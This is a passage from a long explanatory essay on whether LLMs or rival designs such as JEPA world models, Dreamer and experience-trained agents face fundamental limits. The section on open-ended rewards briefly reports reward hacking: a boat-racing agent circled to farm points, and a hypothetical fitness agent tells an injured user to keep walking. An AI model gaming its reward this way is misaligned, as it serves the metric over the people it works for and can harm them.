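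Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one go, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Even a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps without an error requires an error rate of about one step in 3,000. Sinha and colleagues also rearrange LeCun's formula to show that when a model is already accurate, cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long. A small gain on a short test can therefore hide a large gain on long ones.

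The ability to recover from errors changes the result most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 10% chance per step of returning. Its chance of being on course then levels off at about 91%, however long the answer gets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality with length, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. A model that runs its own program, reads the error message and fixes the fault breaks that assumption. The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that models can also correct themselves while reasoning.

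An outside checker helps even more. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an unchecked proof would be flawless about once in 24 million attempts. Because Lean rejects a faulty step, a model can replace it before later steps depend on it. Miranda proposes measuring whether models with such a checker follow LeCun's formula or one that allows for recovery from errors, but reports no results yet.

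Performance on long tasks gives indirect evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the test tasks were too easy for the newest models. METR also found that, on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 apparently failed mainly because it lacked a particular skill, since most tasks would have had mixed results if random slips were the main cause.

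LeCun's formula is therefore a poor description of current LLMs, though errors can still build up in them. The formula isn't specific to language. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to networks that solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where ten discs need 1,023 moves. With an error rate of 5% per move, such a network would practically never finish. GraphCast feeds its own forecast back in 40 times, and Sinha and colleagues note that video generators have trouble keeping long videos consistent. Errors can build up in these networks as they can in LLMs, and the networks usually have nothing like Lean to catch a mistake. The hospital's scan reader doesn't have this problem, because it gives its whole answer at once.

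### What text leaves out

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. In the March 2024 interview he estimated that an LLM learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much.

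LeCun's comparison between the data a child takes in and the data used to train LLMs is fragile. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, he put the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount used to train the largest LLMs. Bytes are also a bad measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while a physics textbook puts centuries of observation into a few megabytes. Lex Fridman made a similar objection when he interviewed LeCun, adding that even jokes about spilled cups contain information about gravity. LeCun replied that people don't bother to write down what everyone knows, so most of what babies learn never appears in text.

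The robot experiments partly support LeCun, since pretraining on pictures seemed to help more than pretraining on text. But he went further in April 2026, when he said that systems built on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That claim is too strong, since robots that start from a vision-language model do much better than those trained from scratch.

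If the limits come from training on text, they apply to LLMs and not to neural networks in general. But LeCun also thinks the LLM training method fails on video. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, while the possible next frames of a video are too many to list. If a camera turns to show the rest of a room, no network can predict the pattern of the carpet. LeCun says his group spent about ten years trying to train networks this way without getting them to learn useful descriptions of images. He prefers networks that predict a summary of the scene and ignore unpredictable details.

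In one of the approaches LeCun's group tried, the network received an extra input that stood for everything about the future it couldn't predict. He called the results "a complete failure". Google's hurricane model now uses random inputs in a similar way, and it works. However, temperature and pressure vary much more smoothly than the texture of a carpet in a video, and the hurricane model only has to forecast well, while LeCun wanted networks that learned to understand images. So his argument may apply to some kinds of video prediction, but not to every network that predicts a continuous world.

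The supply of text is also limited. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the internet is finite and that artificial data can't make up for it. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. People would have to work out how to do this before they could write suitable training data, so the drone could never learn more than its makers knew. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained largely in simulators, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators.

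AlphaProof is a counterexample, because it learned from problem statements that Gemini had produced and from its own proofs. But Lean could check those proofs, and nothing can check a simulated bat as easily. Other networks have data limits too. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather data, and each additional year of data takes a year to collect. All these fields therefore risk running out of data, but they would do so at different times.

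### Imitating people

Sutton objects mainly to what LLMs learn from. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said that LLMs learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In his view, an LLM has no goal because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model gets no signal that it was mistaken. He concluded that LLMs are the wrong starting point even for systems that will later learn from experience.

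Patel objected that developers already train LLMs by reinforcement learning, and that a model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad must in some sense have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics only requires working out the consequences of known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the world.

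Reinforcement learning considerably weakens the objection that LLMs merely imitate people. When a model writes a program and is scored on whether it passes its tests, the model learns from the result of its own action and can find solutions that no person wrote. The remaining objection is that this learning stops when the model is deployed. In the 2026 interview, Sutton complained that "the weights never change" while people use an LLM. Javed knew of partial exceptions. He believed that the coding tool Cursor updated its autocomplete model with data from many users at once, though this is still far from a model learning one user's habits as it works.

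*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary, replies that a system can keep learning even if the LLM inside it doesn't. For example, an agent can write notes about a project and read them the next day. Notes work for facts and instructions, but it is less clear that they could replace the practice that makes a surgeon or tennis player better.

Other neural networks can have fixed weights too. The hospital's scan reader doesn't learn from its mistakes, and regulators generally want it to stay the same. Weights are kept fixed partly because continuing to train a network on new examples can destroy what it learned from old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a scan reader that trained for a week on images from a new machine might get worse at reading images from the old one.

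Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure includes giving each weight its own learning speed, so that new examples barely change the weights that hold important older knowledge. Javed doubts that anyone could add this to an existing LLM, but he thinks developers could train a new foundation model with it from scratch. If they are right, a solution would help both LLMs and other networks, and an LLM company could adopt it as easily as its rivals could.

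Sutton's broader complaint is that deep learning is bad at applying what it learned in one situation to another. Training adjusts the weights until they solve the examples, he says, and nothing in the method favours a solution that will also work elsewhere. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept changing it until it did. If he is right, the same weakness affects networks used for weather, proteins and robots.

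### Outside the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he described small networks trained to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number, they copied the other digits but still put a 0 at the end. A person would have seen that the task was copying. The networks had a separate set of weights for each output digit, and the last digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights for the last digit were trained to produce 0 whatever the input.

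A network that used the same weights for every digit would pass this test, so the failure depends partly on the design. But it has nothing to do with the network's size or with language, and larger networks of other kinds sometimes fail in the same way. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed every storm of Category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

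Deciding what counts as outside an LLM's training data is harder. Adam Brown, the Google researcher who debated LeCun, points to Olympiad problems that were not in the models' training data. Sutton answers that nobody knows what a model was trained on, because developers use so much data. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been in the training data in 2026, because none existed, though many of the techniques it uses probably were. The strict claim that networks can only repeat variations of their training data is therefore false for LLMs, though the weaker claim that networks get less reliable as tasks get less familiar is well supported.

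Neural networks in general share this weaker limit, but LLMs now have more ways around it. Given an unfamiliar problem, an LLM can try several approaches, run a program to test them and discard those that fail. A network that reads medical scans only outputs a number, which may indicate as much confidence for an unfamiliar disease as for a familiar one.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet built a series of tests around this distinction between knowing and learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent.

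François Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour the insides of closed shapes yellow. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising the answers to old ones doesn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

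For years, larger LLMs made little difference to scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that runs the tests, models that answer immediately still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. The best result in the 2024 contest, 53.5%, came from a network that was trained further on each puzzle it was given. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored higher. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concludes that ARC-AGI-1 required more than scaling up the earlier kind of deep learning.

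ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine several rules. A typical one takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier version. At first o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6% and the best contest entry 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a program that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers scored 54%, at $30 per puzzle. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

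Some of this rise may come from practice. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had clearly seen many such puzzles. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. A high score then reflects thorough training on this kind of puzzle, and Chollet wanted to exclude skill gained that way.

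ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random doesn't work. People could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

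That lead lasted about six months. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to give each model's better set-up for ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
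| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Even the lower score is far above the result in March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software designed around the test.

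Astra also did well by Chollet's own measure. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. People still cost far less. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay human testers for nearly 1,500 games.

These results also bear on Sutton's claim that LLMs do not learn how a world works from what happens in it. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what the game did. It learned this without any change to its weights. But the games are small and always respond in the same way, and ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. Training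 on similar games may also have contributed, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

Chollet's original criticism applied to any neural network that answers in a single pass, whether or not it handles language. LLMs have largely overcome this limit on his tests by reasoning before they answer. Most networks that read scans, forecast weather or detect fraud still work in a single pass, so they are now more limited than LLMs in this respect.

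### No free lunch

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against aiming for one general system. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this theorem in 1997 for optimisation, the search for the input that gives the best result. They showed that all search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem has the same weight. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

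Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples, and a small case shows why it is true. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. The 16 possible strings form eight pairs that differ only in the last digit. Whatever the program guesses, it is right for one string in each pair and wrong for the other, so every rule for guessing is right for exactly eight of the 16.

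The theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues when they reject definitions of general intelligence that cover every task a computer could perform, but it gives very little support to their preference for specialists on real tasks. Most of the problems it averages over are pure noise, in which past data can't help predict future data. In the real world, tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and neighbouring parts of an X-ray tend to belong to the same organ. A method that assumes such regularities can beat chance on all these tasks at once without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also applies equally to specialised methods, so it gives no reason to expect LLMs to stall before other networks.

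Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is better. A system with fixed computing power has less for each task the more tasks it has to learn, and training on one task can make a network worse at another. They conclude that predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. But the argument holds only if the tasks have little in common, since, as they concede, learning several related tasks together can help.

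The evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation is mixed. AlphaFold supports it, but general models overtook AlphaProof in mathematics, and GPT-4 was better than BloombergGPT at calculations from company reports. Goldfeder and colleagues count many general models as specialised because they send each input to a specialised part of the network. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test, because any successful general model can then be counted as a collection of specialists.

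Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. They reply that real people have limited time and memory and can do only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both claims can be true, and we can't tell from either one whether a hospital should buy a specialised scan reader.

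### Does uniformity slow discovery?

The same paper claims that "homogeneity kills research". Once most researchers use one design, they also share its software and tests, which makes it the easiest design to improve. The field may then be stuck with a design that it can't replace with a better one without first accepting worse results. Goldfeder and colleagues describe LLMs as such a design, partly because of LeCun's argument about compounding errors, which is now one of their weaker reasons.

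Those who argue that concentrating on one design has slowed discovery give no measurement of a slowdown. Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research stopped growing around 2017, but since then the field has produced AlphaFold and AI weather models. A common design also lets improvements spread, as attention did from translation to images, proteins and weather. But nobody can count the ideas that researchers would have had if they had worked on something else. The claim is plausible, especially given how long neural networks were neglected, but the evidence for it is mostly historical.

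How much a variety of network designs would help also depends on which critic is right. If the trouble with LLMs is that they learn from text, a network that learns from video is a real alternative. But if Sutton is right that the standard way of training neural networks generalises badly, that network will have the same weakness, as will most of the other designs researchers now propose as replacements.

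## World models and learning from experience as possible successors

Two start-ups have each raised about a billion dollars to build alternatives to LLMs. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is developing world models, which predict how an environment will change, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence wants to build agents that learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. Earlier systems of both kinds steer robot arms and play chess, so we can check what they do well and which parts they share with language models.

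### Three technologies with one name

Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model". People now use it for technologies that have little in common. AMI Labs favours networks that predict a numerical summary of what will happen next, which isn't meant for people to view. World Labs and Google DeepMind generate video or three-dimensional scenes that people can watch or explore. Other researchers train a network to imitate a game or a machine so that an agent can practise on the imitation.

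Success with one kind of world model is weak evidence for the others. A network may generate convincing scenes but be useless for planning a robot's next movement, or plan movements well but be unable to generate images.

### How a JEPA learns from video

LeCun favors a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The best-documented version is V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues built at Meta before he left. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video (Assran, Bardes et al., *V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

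In training, a program cuts a short video clip into blocks, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long, and hides many of them. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its encoding. A second network, the predictor, uses these encodings and the positions of the hidden blocks to predict the encoding of each hidden block.

To check the guesses, the program runs the whole clip through another copy of the encoder and compares the guesses with the resulting encodings. If the true encoding of a block is (0.2, 0.9) and the guess is (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In the largest version, each encoding has 1,408 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error. Because a JEPA doesn't have to generate the missing pixels, its encodings can leave out blades of grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across the grass.

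This method can fail if the encoder gives every block the same numbers, because the predictor can then predict them perfectly even though they contain no information. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by moving the weights of the encoder's second copy a tiny fraction of the way towards the main encoder's after each training step, instead of training the copy directly. This prevents the two from quickly settling on a constant output. It works in practice, although a constant output would still give an error of zero.

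*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a JEPA that needs no slow copy. Its training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the encodings, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) explains. The penalty is small if the encodings of different scenes spread out like a bell curve and large if they are all alike, so giving every scene the same encoding is no longer a good solution. *GURU* (2026) cites proofs that a JEPA with this kind of penalty recovers the hidden variables that drive a system, as long as the system's rules never change and chance only adds noise. A street full of drivers who react to one another probably doesn't meet those conditions.

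V-JEPA 2's encodings contain useful information about what people are doing. Assran and colleagues trained a small extra network to turn them into predictions of what a cook would do one second later, such as "wash sink". The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which contained an LLM and had eight times as many weights. This is one of the clearest cases of a system without an LLM beating a system with one, though the earlier system is much older than today's LLMs.

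More data and larger networks improved V-JEPA 2 only slightly. Training on eleven times as many videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and tripling the number of weights added another 1.5 points. The average had started at about 84%, so there was little room to improve.

### Choosing a robot's movements

V-JEPA 2 could fill in the gaps in a video, but it could not predict the effects of a robot's movements. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the encoding of the current camera image, the position of the robot's hand and a proposed movement, and outputs the encoding of the image a quarter of a second later.

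To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph and runs 800 random movements through the predictor. For each one, it measures the distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the photograph. Suppose moving left gives a distance of 9, moving down gives 6 and moving forward gives 4. The next 800 candidates will mostly be variations on moving forward. After ten rounds, the robot makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

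The researchers tested this in two laboratories absent from the training recordings, with ten attempts at each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot program trained to imitate more than a million human demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup to a new place | 80% | 15% |
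| Move a box to a new place | 65% | 10% |

The robot apparently moved cups more reliably than it grasped them, although it has to grasp a cup to move it. With only 20 attempts per task, some of the difference could be luck. The researchers also gave the robot extra help with moving objects by showing it two photographs of intermediate stages.

They needed these photographs because the planner looked only one movement ahead. Longer plans accumulate errors and run into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

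Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never moved a cup or a box to the right place, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) still cites this 15-fold speed difference as an advantage of JEPA. But DreamZero, the video-based robot program discussed earlier, makes about seven predictions a second, so the advantage has probably shrunk.

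JEPA planners have not yet had a breakthrough. In January, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called their performance "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May preprints from LeCun's circle found current models brittle.

AMI Labs has said little about its own systems. Its co-founder Pascale Fung argued in a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026 that LLMs learn about the world only second-hand. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that one of her examples was IntPhys 2, which tests intuitive physics, such as whether objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. People were almost always right, generative models scored 55.6% at best, and a JEPA did better than the general models but worse than people. Some of the LLM scores in her talk came from models as old as GPT-4o,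 so they are weak evidence about the LLMs of late 2026. In September another AMI executive, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Worlds that people can explore

Google DeepMind's first Genie, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One network learned to label the change between successive frames with one of eight codes, and a second learned to produce the later frame from the earlier ones and the code. The codes therefore came to represent players' actions, such as jumping or walking right, and a person could use them as buttons to control a generated game.

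Later versions produced three-dimensional worlds. In August 2025, Genie 3 generated them from written descriptions at 24 frames a second, but The Decoder reported that sessions lasted only a few minutes and that agents could perform few actions. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, which has sound and better physics, on October 27. It is open only to selected testers. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), Google admits that objects can still drift over time. For example, a castle might gain a tower while the player is around the corner, and changes like this could ruin a robot's training.

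World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, concentrates on keeping space consistent. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that attaches every picture it receives to a position in three-dimensional space before it generates new views. From one photograph of a garden, Atlas generated an aerial view that reproduced the garden but made up the surrounding buildings. With two more photographs, it reproduced the buildings correctly too. World Labs says Atlas reconstructs scenes better than specialised programs and improves with more training computation. Atlas can turn a video of a real place into a simulation for robots, but it doesn't choose the robots' actions.

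Google researchers compare world models today to LLMs in 2021, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. If they are right, world models are about a year away from their equivalent of ChatGPT, but technologies that later fail can look just as promising at this stage.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, uses a world model to train an agent. The agent plays a game and stores what happened. The world model is a network that learns from these records to predict the reward and the next state, which it represents as a short list of numbers. The agent then uses these predictions to practise, starting from a stored moment and trying about 15 imagined actions in a row. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more predicted reward than expected. Because the agent can practise far more on predictions than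 in the real game, it needs less real experience.

The third version of Dreamer, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Collecting them requires a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. The method is general, but it trained a new network for each task, whereas one LLM can handle thousands of tasks with the same weights.

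Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only in its own simulation. It then found a diamond in the real game in fewer than 1% of attempts.

An agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in its simulator. In their 2018 paper, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of the game Doom. It discovered a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but this didn't work in the real game. The researchers reduced the problem by making the simulation more random.

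### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. Its network receives a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first, both outputs are useless. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore several hundred continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which provides better examples for the next round of training.

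AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of Google's AI chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing six. Its successor, MuZero, did not need the rules to plan. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves within an internal summary of the game, somewhat like a JEPA, but it also learned from rewards.

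This success depended on having a clear winner and an exact simulator that took little compute to run. DeepMind's next big target, the video game StarCraft II, was harder because a player chooses among an enormous number of actions at every moment, so random play almost never wins. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, started by imitating human games. It eventually outranked 99.8% of human players, but DeepMind found that it was far weaker without the human examples. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three people who worked on AlphaStar with Silver have joined his company, so Ineffable should know this difficulty well.

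### Rewards for open-ended tasks

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose extending this kind of learning to ordinary life. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act through software and sensors, and their rewards would come from measurable results instead of people's opinions of their answers. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on opinions can't discover a strategy that its human judges don't appreciate.

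Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents never got from games such as chess, where rules determine the winner, to open-ended problems such as giving someone a good education, where the reward is hard to define. They suggest that a neural network could choose measurements and combine them into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

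An agent can raise a measurement without giving the user what they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. A fitness agent rewarded for steps could tell someone with a sprained ankle to keep walking. User feedback might correct this, but only after the user noticed the problem, and the agent would again depend on human judgement.

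Experience in the real world also accumulates slowly. If a fitness agent had a million users and each month of advice to a user counted as one trial, it would need almost four years to collect as many trials as AlphaZero played games of chess in nine hours. Silver and Sutton suggest that a world model could predict how a user's heart rate would respond, which would let the agent practise on those predictions. The world model would then have to be accurate, and the agent could learn to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom player did.

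Ineffable is the best-funded company pursuing this approach. Kahn mentions several other new laboratories founded by well-known researchers, but describes only Ineffable as committed to reinforcement learning. Sutton joined Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in 2023. Ineffable had no product in June, when *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its choice of supplier, so the evidence for its approach comes from older results in games and mathematics.

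### What the alternatives share with language models

| System | Contains a trained LLM? | Methods in common | Resources in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | No, though developers can attach one | Transformers, filling in hidden pieces | AI chips, Meta's budget |
| Dreamer (third version) | No | Neural network training | One AI chip is enough for a task |
| Genie 4 | Gemini models guide it | Probably step-by-step generation, as in Genie 3 | Google's chips and budget |
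| Atlas | No, but it learned partly from text | Transformer, step-by-step generation | AI chips |
| AlphaZero | No | Neural network and reinforcement learning | Google's AI chips |

Genie 4 depends most directly on LLMs. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, one Gemini model keeps the simulated world close to reality, and others do reasoning that helps keep it coherent. The agents that practise in these worlds may also contain an LLM. Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini, in worlds generated by Genie 3.

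A language model can also be just an interface. V-JEPA 2's robot was given its goals as photographs, which would be tedious in a real kitchen. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that keeps the V-JEPA 2 encoder and adds written instructions. A small, existing language model is probably enough for this, so systems that use one this way would hardly be affected if LLMs stopped improving.

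Dependence on the LLM industry's resources is harder to avoid. Ineffable rents Nvidia's newest chips from Google Cloud, so it relies on two companies that earn a great deal from LLMs. After a crash, a university could continue work on DreamerV3 and AlphaZero's basic method, but not on Genie.

Like LLMs, these systems also tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, a weakness of neural networks that learning from experience has not removed. KataGo, a program that uses AlphaZero's method, plays Go better than any human. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find its weaknesses, and in 2023 an amateur player beat KataGo without a computer's help by using a trick that opponent had found. The trick was to build a large circle of stones, a pattern that rarely came up when KataGo played itself.

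### Whether language models could absorb both ideas

Sceptics argue that LLMs may not need a separate world model, because they may develop one while learning to predict text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It had never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet the researchers could work out the state of almost every square from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to flip a disc, the transformer started to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to make its predictions.

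Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much worse model of the world in a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Almost 100% of its directions were valid, but the street map they implied contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid directions fell to 67%. A network can therefore predict well while representing the world badly, and the fault may appear only when something changes. Both studies used small transformers instead of full LLMs. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games are a world model in words and code, though only of very simple worlds.

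LLM developers could also adopt the new methods. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) mentions one robot system that trains a vision-language-action model to forecast future states with a JEPA, and another that feeds V-JEPA's encodings into an existing model. Assran and colleagues themselves attached V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, and the combination set records for models of its size on several video question-answering tests. Reinforcement learning is already part of LLM training, and two of Silver and Sutton's examples of learning from experience, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning models, involve LLMs.

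One practical reason to combine reinforcement learning with LLMs is that an agent learns from reward only after it has earned some. An agent that typed at random would almost never produce a working program, because 40 keys allow about 10³² strings of just 20 characters. An LLM trained on a lot of code will get some programs right on its first attempts, so it has successes to learn from. AlphaStar needed human games for the same reason, and the need for early successes is a serious objection to training an agent from scratch.

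Even so, a method that researchers add to LLMs could later replace them, as attention replaced the translation networks it was first added to. If a JEPA attached to an LLM gradually took over planning and memory, the language model might end up doing little more than reading instructions.

### What would count as matching language models

To match LLMs on general tasks, a system would need to handle many unrelated tasks with one set of weights. Dreamer hasn't shown this, because it learned each of its 150 tasks separately. ARC-AGI-3 would be a good first test, since its games involve no language and GPT-6.2 has already solved them all. If a JEPA that had never learned from text could work out those unfamiliar games in about as few actions as GPT-6.2, that would be strong evidence that general problem-solving doesn't require pretraining on language.

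LLMs also fill in tax returns and repair software, and a rival built on a world model would need some language ability to understand such requests. Researchers could test where the rival's ability came from by replacing its language component with a much older and smaller one. If the system still did the work equally well, most of its ability must have come from the world model. If its performance fell sharply, it would be better described as an LLM with a world model attached.

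Learning from experience needs a longer test. Researchers could give two agents the same unfamiliar job, such as running a warehouse, for six months. One would be an LLM that kept notes while its weights stayed fixed, and the other would update its weights as it worked. Silver and Sutton's case would be much stronger if the second agent kept improving after the first had stopped, without forgetting how to do its earlier jobs. To support the claim that LLMs could be replaced completely, the second agent would also have to start without an LLM's weights.

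## Program search, hybrid systems and brain-inspired designs

World models and learning from experience have attracted billions of dollars. Researchers are pursuing several other ideas with much less money. The most radical, a learning algorithm that works like the human brain's, doesn't exist yet.

### Searching for a program

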